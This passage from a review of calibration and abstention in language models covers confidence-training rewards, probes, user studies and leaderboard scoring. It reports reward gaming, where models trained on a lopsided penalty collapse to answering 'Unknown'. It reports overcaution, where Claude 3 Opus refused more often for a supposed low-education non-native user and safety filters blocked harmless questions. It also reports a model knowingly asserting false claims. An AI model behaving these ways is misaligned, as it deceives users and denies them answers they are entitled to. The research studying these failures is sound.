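RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, though, its calibration error was still 21 to 25 points, which is large enough to make a 75% confidence threshold unreliable.

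The training reward affected calibration much more than the prompt did. Asking the model trained with a binary reward to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence score reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 points to only 34. Leaving that analysis out of the RLCR model's replies raised its error from 3 points to 9, but made the replies less than half as long.

A separate model trained to predict whether the binary-trained model was right did about as well as RLCR on familiar questions, and ranked answers to the mathematics problems better, with an AUROC of 0.78. It did worse on unfamiliar questions and requires the developer to run two models. RLCR matched that 0.78 when Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR training, but accuracy on the other subjects fell to 44%.

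### What later experiments found

The two parts of the reward must be carefully balanced. If the Brier penalty counts double, answer B honestly reported at 20% confidence earns −0.12 on average, which is less than the absurd answer earns. The absurd answer also beats any other honestly reported answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with several versions of the reward to see whether models would exploit this.

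With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell below 0.1% on every dataset. With the doubled penalty, accuracy on the paper's version of HotpotQA fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, which suggests the model was giving up selectively. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one mathematics set and barely changed on another. Some models output "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The original RLCR weighting kept accuracy within about two points of correctness-only training throughout.

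Accuracy can fall even when the training formula does not, in theory, reward bad answers. Tan and colleagues also trained with such a formula, the one behind the Behavioral Alignment Score, and accuracy on the easier problems in one mathematics set dropped from 53% to 33%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, repeated RLCR on the newer Qwen3-8B and reproduced the main result. Calibration error on eight mathematics sets was 14 points with RLCR and 32 with a binary reward, and accuracy was slightly higher with RLCR. But the model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 10% lower. During training, calibration error fell without any rise in AUROC, although the finished model's AUROC on the mathematics tests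 was 0.82, up from 0.72 before training.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence levels that models state before training starts. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of replies stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. A model that almost never states 20% confidence gets almost no feedback showing that 20% would have been better, so training mostly shifts its stated confidence among a few high values.

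To address this, they fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is halfway between the share of answers that were right and that answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. On a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%, which still average to 40% across all the answers. The training set contains equal numbers of examples at every target, so the model practises reporting low confidence as well as high. It learns the reasoning only from right answers. RLCR then reached a calibration error of 9 points and an AUROC of 0.86 in mathematics, but on general questions it still had an error of 18 points and an AUROC of 0.71.

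Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, compute confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model write a number. If the correct confidence is 70%, a model that writes 60% half the time and 80% half the time is right on average, but the variation adds 0.01 to its expected Brier penalty. Their method, CREDO, reserves one token for high confidence and one for low, and takes the high-confidence token's share of their combined probability as the confidence. This value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly, without the model first having to generate a better number. In mathematics and coding, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared, but it requires access to the model's output probabilities. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number and also uses the confidence that the model expresses during its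 reasoning.

### Why a required report avoids the collapse

Penalizing errors can lead a model to refuse every question, but requiring an answer and a confidence in every reply prevents this. If the model reports confidence c and its true chance of being right is p, training adjusts c in proportion to p − c, so the correction is strongest when c is furthest from p.

Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier penalty in the reward. Under RLCR's equal weights, a model that improves from never being right to being right 10% of the time gains only 0.01 points on average, which is a weak incentive to work on hard questions. If correctness counts double, it gains 0.11. They also recommend keeping the threshold out of training. When they made the score constant below the threshold, accurate reports in that range scored no better than inaccurate ones, and the learned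 confidence moved to the threshold.

In a simulation with an error penalty of 4.5 and a strong signal of which questions were easy, this design reached 97% of the best possible score, while a model trained to abstain answered no questions. Che and colleagues then trained real models on the mixture of questions that had produced the collapse. Over three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier penalty of 0.05.

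Those figures support the design, but not yet the use of a confidence number written by the model, because the confidence in these experiments came from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe worked poorly in the smaller model, where it at first withheld about half of the answers to questions that the model could get right more than 90% of the time.

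### Comparing the sources of a confidence signal

A deployer can estimate a model's confidence in an answer in four main ways: ask the model to state a number, read the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree, or train a probe on the model's activations.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these signals on short factual questions. They trained their probe on quiz questions from TriviaQA and tested it on that set and three others, including a version of SimpleQA. The table gives calibration errors in points for Qwen3-14B. The last two rows are for versions of the model trained to state a confidence taken from another signal.

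| Signal | TriviaQA | Average of three unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 17.8 | 54.2 |
| Stated number, rescaled using TriviaQA | 1.3 | 27.4 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 25.1 | 69.5 |
| Probe | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Stated number, trained on agreement | 6.3 | 23.6 |
| Stated number, trained on probe scores | 1.2 | 9.9 |

The unfamiliar questions were also much harder. The model got 73% of the TriviaQA questions right but only 26% of the others, so the error of a model that always reported 90% confidence would rise from 17 points to 64. Much of the deterioration in the first row comes from this drop in accuracy. The probe did adjust to the harder questions. It also ranked answers better than the stated number did on every set, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.81 on one of the unfamiliar sets.

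The evidence on word probabilities is mixed. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models on multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning. The probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the models' stated confidence. Xi and colleagues found the reverse on TriviaQA, where word probabilities scored 0.64 and stated confidence scored 0.83. One likely reason is that a reasoning model reaches its answer before writing it out. As Damani and colleagues point out, the final words then look nearly certain whether or not the answer is right.

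Probes do not always work well either. The one Damani and colleagues trained on the network's last layer had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 on other subjects. Xi and colleagues got their best results about 60% to 65% of the way through the network and found that performance on unfamiliar questions worsened towards the last layer. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also used different models and questions.

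Even the better probe mainly detects which questions the model knows the answers to. When distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question, it had an AUROC of only 0.65, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score was barely better than taking a majority vote. In mathematics, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

Agreement between samples can be measured without access to the model's internals, but it typically takes about ten times as much computing. It also fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that agreement was the best uncertainty signal for correcting errors that change with the wording of a question, and that internal activations were best for errors that persist. The hardest cases are persistent errors that a model still asserts when the prompt allows it to say "I don't know".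 Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed, on average, half of these errors. Xi and colleagues saw something similar on multiple-choice questions. When a model chose the same wrong answer in every order of the options, all the signals averaged between 65% and 89%, and the probe's average was 67%.

A probe's scores can also be used to train the model to state its confidence more accurately, which helps when users see only text. Xi and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer each training question 20 times, replaced its stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. In one example, the model was asked which British city was the first European City of Culture and answered "York" with 85% confidence. The correct answer is Glasgow, and the probe lowered the figure to 66%, which is still too high for a wrong answer. Across the unfamiliar sets, however, the training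 cut calibration error from 54 points to 10.

Xi and colleagues also tried using the share of the model's 20 answers that were correct as the training target. This share was a more accurate estimate of the model's ability on each question, but training on it produced a worse model, with an error of 23 points. They suggest that a model can learn to report what its own activations contain, but has to memorise any other variation in its success rate question by question.

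### Confidence in ordinary words and within long answers

A chatbot that attached a percentage to every sentence would be tiresome to read, so a developer could instead train a model to choose from a few labels. When Wang and colleagues used "low", "medium" and "high" with RLCR and their extra fine-tuning, AUROC in mathematics was 0.80, compared with 0.86 for percentages. Three labels can't separate an answer that is 75% likely to be right from one that is 95% likely.

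Other training methods make the reward depend on how an answer is worded. Damani and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal in which a speaker model is rewarded according to how much confidence a simulated listener infers from its reply. "It was definitely York" and "it may have been York" can earn different rewards although the answer is the same. The result depends on whether the listener infers about as much confidence from hedged wording as people would.

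A developer can also separate estimating confidence from expressing it in words. Yeh and colleagues built a program that rewrites answers so that their hedges match a calibrated confidence. The program can start from word probabilities, agreement between samples, or how confident the original answer sounded. In principle, it could instead use the probability reported by a model trained with RLCR.

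In a long answer, each claim needs its own confidence score. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and co-workers that adds a score to every sentence and trains it with the logarithmic rule. The penalty is 2.3 points for a false sentence marked 90% and 0.1 for a true one. A deployer could then remove or flag the low-confidence sentences in a biography, for example. The method needs a fact-checker for every sentence during training, so the model also learns the checker's mistakes. It also rewards only the confidence scores, so it doesn't directly train the model to include more true and useful facts.

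### Whether a stated number can be trusted

A model's stated confidence is text that it generates, so the model could make it up just as it makes up a birthday. Kumaran's experiment gives some support to this concern. Models answered a question and rated their confidence as a number, then saw the answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by a median of 0.20 in AUROC. For word probabilities, the gap was 0.02. After Kumaran removed what stated confidence shared with word probabilities, the remainder barely predicted correctness but still predicted the decision. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

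If a model gives 90% to York in one reply and 90% to Glasgow in another reply to the same question, at least one figure is wrong. Qwen3-14B's confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 200% on a third of TriviaQA questions before the probe training, and on 13% afterwards.

Kumaran tested models as released, whereas RLCR trains a model by scoring its stated confidence against whether the answer was right. This raised AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.50 to 0.69, which shows that training can tie stated confidence to correctness, though loosely. Training only the final confidence figure can leave it inconsistent with the rest of the reply. Xi and colleagues tested ConfTuner, which trains this way, and found that among replies that also gave a confidence during the reasoning, the two figures differed by more than 20 points in 28%. The probe-trained model, whose training changed both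 figures together, had a gap that large in 0.1% of such replies.

Users may also misread an accurate number. Yeh and colleagues note that people reason poorly with numerical probabilities, and hedging words mean different things to different readers. Applying the threshold in software avoids much of this, because the user sees either an answer or "I don't know". But with a threshold of 75%, an answer at 76% looks the same as one at 99%. Xi and colleagues warn that people may rely more on a model whose confidence is usually accurate, so its errors on unfamiliar questions could do more harm than the same errors from an obviously overconfident model.

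A model can also be well calibrated on average even when its reported confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had a calibration error of 3 points, but its Brier penalty of 0.21 was only slightly better than the 0.24 it would have got by reporting 62% on every question. Wang and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.86 in mathematics, which shows that training can achieve better separation on familiar material. For any other use, the deployer can test the threshold on a sample of real questions and count how many answers pass and how many of those are right.

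## What the remedies cost

Raising a confidence threshold removes some right answers along with wrong ones. The remedies can also use more computing power, annoy users, and leave some groups with fewer answers than others.

### Right answers lost

The first drawback shows up when a model withholds its least confident answers first and its error rate (the share of all questions it answers wrongly) is plotted against coverage (the share it answers). If confidence carries no information, the curve is a straight line down to zero, because each withheld answer is as likely to be wrong as any other. The better confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the more steeply errors fall at first.

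Suppose a calibrated model faces 1,000 questions and its confidence is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The last column compares each threshold with the one in the row above.

| Threshold | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld per wrong one avoided | Same ratio, last step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 | – | – |
| 50% | 375 | 125 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 219 | 31 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
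| 90% | 95 | 5 | 0.82 | 4.7 |

As the confidence threshold rises, avoiding each further error means withholding more right answers. Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% withholds 124 right answers to avoid 26 wrong ones. An answer exactly at the threshold t is right with probability t, so withholding such answers loses t/(1 − t) right answers for each wrong one avoided. This ratio equals the error penalty L.

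A second calibrated model might also get 500 right, but assign 95% confidence to half its answers and 5% to the rest. At any threshold between those two figures, it would give 475 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The first model gives less than half as many right answers at a 75% threshold, and makes more errors. The first model has an AUROC of 0.83 and the second 0.95. The trade-off disappears only at an AUROC of 1, where every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

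Real signals fall short of that. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested a method on multiple-choice reasoning questions with seven models, and its average AUROC was 0.79. Their rule for withholding answers left 71% of the questions answered, and about 90% of those answers were right, nine points better than answering everything. Per hundred questions, the rule withheld about 17 right answers and 12 wrong ones, or 1.4 right answers for each wrong one. The ratio is high because the models were right about 80% of the time, so there were few errors to catch. Withholding at random would have withheld about four right answers for each wrong one.

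A low ratio of right answers lost to errors avoided can therefore be misleading. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite 2B to abstain on mathematics problems it had got wrong, then trained it with different rewards for abstaining. Raising the reward from −0.8 to 0 cut its right answers from 32 to 2 per hundred and its wrong ones from 60 to 2. It lost only 0.53 right answers per error avoided, but withholding answers at random would have lost 0.54. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested did much better than chance, losing about 0.2 to 0.5 right answers per error avoided, compared with 1 to 2.5 for withholding answers at random from the same models.

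### Extra computation

The consistency check takes three model calls per question, but the two answers can be generated at the same time, so the user waits about as long as two calls take. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on their experiment, or about a cent for each of the roughly 260,000 calls its design required. At that price, the check adds about two cents to the cost of each question.

Measuring agreement among many samples takes more computation. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports that it usually requires 10 to 20 answers per question. Processing the samples together can limit the added delay. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for estimating uncertainty, reports that doing so kept the time per step nearly constant, while processing them one by one made the time grow in proportion to their number.

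The extra samples may not give a better signal. Pandey and colleagues compared several methods on the same questions, including semantic entropy, which groups ten sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for asking the model once for a percentage. It did slightly better on accuracy averaged across all levels of coverage, at 0.90 to 0.88. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the comparison is weak evidence about open-ended answers.

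Their own method needs only one reply. It divides the number of expressions of doubt in the model's reasoning, such as "maybe", by one plus the number of expressions of checking, such as "let me check". It then combines this ratio with the stated percentage. A quarter of replies contained no expressions of doubt, and 96% of those were right. But the method depends on how much reasoning the developer reveals. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows only a compressed summary of its reasoning. Just seven of its 775 replies contained no expressions of doubt, and four of those were right.

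A model trained to report its confidence needs only one call, though the reply is longer if it includes a written analysis of uncertainty. A probe adds only a small calculation to one pass through the model.

Searching the web and reasoning for longer can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, which a confidence signal cannot do by itself. Their costs vary with how many pages the model reads and how much it writes.

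| Method | Computing per question | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Answer twice and judge | 3 calls | A decision to answer or abstain |
| Agreement among samples | 10 to 20 calls, plus comparing the answers | A confidence estimate |
| Trained confidence report | 1 call, with a longer reply if it includes analysis | A confidence estimate |
| Probe | 1 call and a small calculation | A confidence estimate |
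| Longer reasoning | 1 call with more text | Sometimes a better answer |
| Web search | Several steps, plus the pages read | New evidence |

A deployer can save money by using an expensive method only when a cheap signal calls for it. Suppose a search costs ten times as much as a plain answer. If the model answers every question once and searches only for the 29% of questions whose answers Pandey and colleagues' rule would withhold, the average cost per question is 3.9 times that of a plain answer.

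### How people respond to refusals and expressed doubt

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. In the study, 599 people in the United States each read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers written in advance. True and false answers were equally common, and some groups also saw two or four refusals. Satisfaction with a bare refusal averaged about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

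Giving a reason for refusing, such as not finding enough relevant information, raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when there were two, but made no significant difference when there were four. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) also found that people preferred explained refusals to unexplained ones, though it studied refusals of unsafe requests.

The refusals did not make participants trust the remaining answers more. However, Nahar and colleagues had replaced equal numbers of true and false answers with refusals, so the remaining answers were no more reliable. A model with reasonable judgement would withhold mostly false answers, so the experiment measures the annoyance of abstention without its main benefit of making the remaining answers more reliable.

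Abstention can also make people more willing to take advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had participants make eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group received advice every time. The other group learned that the adviser would give advice only when it was likely to help, and then saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers measured how often participants switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, when both groups received sound advice.

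Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance was 53% with the selective adviser and 38% with the constant one. Among the other 340, it was 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think selective advice spares confident users the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgement. On the two occasions when the selective adviser abstained, the constant adviser recommended a particular good option even to people who had already chosen an equally good one. This may have put confident users off and caused part of the gap in their acceptance.

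Showing a model's uncertainty alongside its answer has had mixed effects. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw uncertain words shaded red. The shading made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere. None of the displays reliably made people's decisions more accurate, possibly because the questions were so hard.

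General warnings don't seem to solve this, since trusting every answer slightly less does little to help people spot the false ones. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about risk lowered people's trust in language models for health information but didn't make them more confident about when to rely on one.

People may also stop admitting their own ignorance when a model always has an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that making AI advice available greatly reduced how often participants withheld an answer, even when they gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and could decline at no cost. This is a reason to have the model abstain, since users who see an uncertain answer may not abstain themselves.

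### Whether abstention would drive users away

Wei Xing argued in The Conversation in 2025 that OpenAI's remedy could ruin the company's product. According to Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, Xing estimated from data in OpenAI's paper that a chatbot would answer "I don't know" to roughly a third of questions. Xing wrote that users accustomed to confident answers "would likely abandon such systems rapidly".

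Abstaining on a third of hard questions is realistic for a cautious model. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores on AA-Omniscience in December 2026 imply that it declined or only partly answered at least about a third of the questions. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figure was about 9%. The rate should be lower on everyday questions, and search reduces it further. GPT-5 with search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, so it abstained on at most about one in twenty questions.

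The predicted reaction is harder to test. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people's overall ratings of the system, which included whether they intended to use it again, were about the same at refusal rates of 0%, 11% and 22%. Wolczynski and colleagues' adviser abstained on two of the first six decisions without a clear loss of acceptance in either group. But both experiments paid people for a single session of about 15 minutes, and neither gave them a rival chatbot to switch to.

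Some users may well leave if a model refuses to answer more often. Nahar and colleagues found that people with a strong need for definite answers gave systems that refused ratings 0.4 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, than one that never did. The same people were worse at telling true answers from false ones, so making a model answer more freely to keep them would expose them to errors they are less likely to notice.

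Erik Velldal, a professor of informatics at the University of Oslo, replied to Xing that people want clear answers, "but not if they're wrong". He also warned that a model that declines too often would not be very useful. The evidence so far supports a similar view, since occasional refusals annoy people without putting them off the system as a whole. However, these experiments did not test how people react after months with a chatbot that declines a third of their everyday questions.

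### Who gets fewer answers

Overall figures can hide how unevenly a model abstains across kinds of question. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gets 900 questions about well-documented people, with a 90% chance of being right on each, and 100 about little-documented people, with a 40% chance. If it answers only when it is at least 75% confident, it answers all of the first kind and none of the second. Coverage is 90% and errors fall from 150 to 90, but anyone asking about the little-documented people gets no answer, even though 40 of the withheld answers would have been right.

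HalluHard found that models often guess about people and works with few published sources. Stricter scoring would replace some invented biographies with admissions of ignorance. This may still be an improvement for the people described, even if the people asking would prefer an answer.

A model that misjudges its knowledge of a subject will also withhold answers it could have got right. Gao and colleagues' Llama model did this on biomedical questions after training on general search queries.

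Refusals can also depend on who is asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies of invented users before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus declined almost 11% of questions when the user was a non-native English speaker with little education, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In one reply, it said the terminology seemed outside the user's "life experiences in your small village". It answered the same questions correctly for other users, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the refusals.

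GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such gap in refusals, though both were less accurate for these users on the questions about misconceptions. All three models are now old, and the invented biographies were often caricatures. The result is still a reason to check whether training a model to abstain makes it abstain more often with some users than with others, particularly now that chatbots retain personal details between conversations.

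The evidence on less common languages is less direct. Zhang and colleagues warn that agents may refuse more often in these languages, but they infer this from the models' weaker performance there, not from measured refusal rates. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked all their questions in English. A developer could measure the effect by translating one set of questions into several languages and publishing coverage and error rate for each. If coverage were lower in one language but the answers there were unusually accurate, the model would be too cautious in that language.

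### Why one threshold cannot suit every use

The usual formula gives an abstention a value of zero, but its real value depends on what the user does next. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one does harm h, and an abstention is worth a. Answering is better when p − (1 − p)h is greater than a, so the threshold becomes

> t = (a + h)/(1 + h)

If the user can easily ask someone else, *a* is positive and the threshold rises. If abstaining causes a harmful delay, *a* is negative and the threshold falls. The values in the next table are illustrative.

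| Use | Harm of a wrong answer (h) | Value of abstaining (a) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia quiz with no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Code that automatic tests will check | 0.1 | 0 | 9% |
| Unsupervised change to a live database | 20 | 0 | 95% |
| Legal citation that a lawyer will look up | 0.5 | 0 | 33% |
| Legal citation filed without checking | 20 | 0 | 95% |
| Drug dose, with a pharmacist available | 50 | 0.5 | 99% |
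| Drug dose, with nobody else to ask | 50 | −5 | 88% |

The threshold varies as much within coding and law as it does between trivia and medicine, mainly because it depends on whether someone checks the answer. A low threshold for legal citations is safe only if the lawyer looks them up, and Villavicencio and colleagues' results suggest that some displays of uncertainty make people check less.

Even two wrong answers to the same question can deserve different penalties. Overstating a lift's load limit can be dangerous, while understating it would mostly cause inconvenience.

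A model with a fixed confidence threshold of 75% would withhold a code suggestion that had a 50% chance of working, even if the user could test it in seconds. It would also give a drug dose that had a 20% chance of being wrong.

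## Why developers and leaderboard maintainers adopt the changes slowly

When a developer trains a model to abstain, the model immediately gives fewer right answers and annoys users. Its accuracy also falls on public leaderboards, where it appears beside rivals' scores. The benefit is fewer false answers, which is harder to show because most leaderboards do not count them. Leaderboard maintainers could change the scoring rules, but that takes extra work and starts arguments.

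### Two developers and one chart

Suppose developers A and B each have a model that behaves like Gemini 3 Pro in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. It gets 71% of SimpleQA right if it always answers, and 61% if it uses the consistency check to decide when to abstain. Each developer's payoff is its lead over the other on an accuracy chart, plus 4 points if its model abstains. The 4 points are an assumed figure for what customers will pay for fewer false answers. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

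| | B guesses | B abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| A guesses | 0, 0 | 10, −6 |
| A abstains when unsure | −6, 10 | 4, 4 |

Developer A does 6 points better by guessing, whether B guesses or abstains. The same is true for B, so both guess and get nothing, although they would get 4 points each if both abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to abstain would not last without someone to enforce it, because either developer could gain 6 points by breaking it.

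Charting net score instead removes the problem. The model with the check gets 52 and the model without it gets 43. Abstaining then beats guessing by 13 points whatever the rival does, so the developers don't need an agreement. The same would happen if customers valued the reduction in false answers at more than 10 points. An open rubric is another solution, because a cautious model can still guess on an accuracy test if the question tells it to.

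In practice, the dilemma is less severe because developers choose which charts to publish when they launch a model, and buyers look at several. A cautious developer can publish its net score and leave out accuracy. The dilemma is most severe where buyers trust an outside ranking that counts only accuracy.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, adding "I think" to a false statement is an improvement, but not answering is better still.

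OpenAI's ranking of the five outcomes assigns no point values, so it is compatible with almost any degree of caution. Suppose a plain correct answer earned 1 point, a hedged correct answer 0.8, an abstention 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a plain wrong answer −1. A model would do best to abstain when its chance of being right was below 38%, hedge between 38% and 71%, and answer plainly above that. If hedged and plain wrong answers instead scored −4 and −9, which keeps OpenAI's order, the model should abstain below 83% and hedge between 83% and 96%.

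The document gives some guidance on which values to use. It calls for more caution when an error could cause financial loss or physical harm, and says a model should mention its uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does. Its examples also rule out lazy abstention. On a hard competition problem, a confident wrong solution and "This question is too hard for me" are both violations, while a model that shows its failed attempts and admits it could not solve the problem has only "minor issues". When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, the model should ask for the name of the medicine. Guessing ibuprofen and replying only "I can't answer that" are both violations.

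OpenAI wants models to express doubt in ordinary language and to give percentages only when asked. A model trained to report its confidence as a number could still comply if software converted the number into words.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the guidelines added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common in unanswerable questions.

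Written guidelines affect a model only through training and testing. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow its written guidelines, the Model Spec. They call the Model Spec a "north star" and say that the company keeps updating its systems to bring them closer to it.

Measured behaviour has not moved steadily in that direction. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.1 had a hallucination rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience, the second lowest of the models tested. For GPT-5.5, released a few months later, the published scores imply a rate of about 86%. The two models probably failed on different questions, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Even so, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to most of the questions it did not answer correctly, although under the guidelines giving no answer is better.

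### Publishing a score and training on it

A developer can report a metric, use it to choose between versions of a model, or turn it into a training reward. Outsiders can usually see only the reporting, which is the weakest evidence of the three that the metric has changed the model.

Anthropic was early to publish the net score. Kalai and colleagues took the term from Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. Anthropic also published the score for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. On factual questions without web search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score. If the additional attempts explain the whole change, slightly fewer than half of them were right.

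Anthropic released the model even though its score had dropped. The drop was small, and the model may have been better in ways that mattered more to the company, so the release doesn't prove that Anthropic ignores the score. But publishing the score clearly did not oblige the company to improve it. Claude Fable 5.1's results on AA-Omniscience changed in much the same way.

The same report describes a fault that a net score cannot detect. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert claims it knew to be false, if it judged them fairly harmless. Better abstention training would not help, because the model already knows the claim is false.

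Google, by contrast, changed its models' behaviour more than its earlier publicity would suggest. Kalai and colleagues cite its November 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of a developer using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline result. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience. By December, Artificial Analysis listed two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, at 4% each. The questions had changed by then, but that could hardly explain so large a fall. Google must have changed what determines whether its models answer, either through training or through some check at the time of use.

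One large developer made its models far more cautious without waiting for the industry to agree on a scoring rule, though its reasons are unknown.

### Old scores, old prompts and new bills

A leaderboard is useful partly because it lets people compare this year's models with last year's, and a new scoring rule means the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its Intelligence Index in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50 although no model had become worse.

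That objection is weaker than it looks for an organisation that runs the tests itself. Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of the index between January and November 2026, and it retests or rescores models when the rules change. The objection is stronger for a benchmark whose results come from many developers testing their own models years apart. Its maintainers can still continue the old series by publishing accuracy beside the new score.

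Rescoring old replies is easy but often pointless. If no model abstains, a penalty of L per wrong answer turns an accuracy of c into a score of (1 + L)c − L, which leaves the models in the same order. With L = 1, for example, accuracies of 90% and 85% become net scores of 80 and 70. The penalty can change the ranking only if some models decline to answer, so maintainers must first give the models a way to abstain and then run the test again.

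Many tests give models no way to decline to answer. For multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, Artificial Analysis asked models to end with a letter, then searched for it using a series of text patterns. The last of the published patterns accepts any capital letter followed by a space or punctuation mark. MMLU-Pro has ten options, labelled A to J, so that pattern would count the reply "I don't know" as option I, and the reply would earn a point whenever option I was correct. The company no longer uses the benchmark, but the example shows that its software was designed on the assumption that every reply would contain an answer.

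Changing the prompt also makes results harder to compare with other people's. Artificial Analysis runs Humanity's Last Exam with the official instructions, word for word, for this reason. If it added a line about penalties, it would be running a different test. The exam's maintainers could add the line, but every earlier result would then come from the old wording.

New runs also cost money. The Decoder reports that running the January 2026 index cost $2,322 for GPT-5.2, $1,574 for Grok 4, $1,510 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $988 for Gemini 3 Pro. Asking every question at four thresholds would raise the total for these four models from about $6,400 to about $25,600. Costs vary widely between models, and in June Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an average of $3.25 per task for Claude Fable 5 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Such sums are trivial for a large developer but might matter to a university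 group that maintains a free leaderboard. Restricting open rubrics to short factual questions would avoid most of the expense, since long tasks for agents account for much of the cost.

### Disagreement over what to count

Scores that count errors are easier to misread than accuracy, which needs no explanation. For example, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, wrongly describes the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers.

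Two reasonable measures can also rank the same models differently. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* calls Claude Opus 5 more prone to hallucinations than Claude Fable 5. On AA-Omniscience in August and September 2026, Opus 5 did give more wrong answers per hundred questions, about 24 to Fable 5's 22, but its hallucination rate was lower, at about 62% to Fable 5's 64%. A maintainer who adopts either measure can expect a complaint from the developer whose model ranks lower on it.

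A maintainer who sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 has to explain why it isn't 0.5 or 3. Accuracy scoring also sets a penalty, of zero, but developers rarely have to defend it because it is the default.

### Refusals and bluffs that graders misread

If abstaining earns credit, a model can gain by declining questions for reasons other than not knowing the answer. This problem arose with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because safety filters blocked some harmless questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's API returned a refusal when a question was flagged. Evaluators could count the refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

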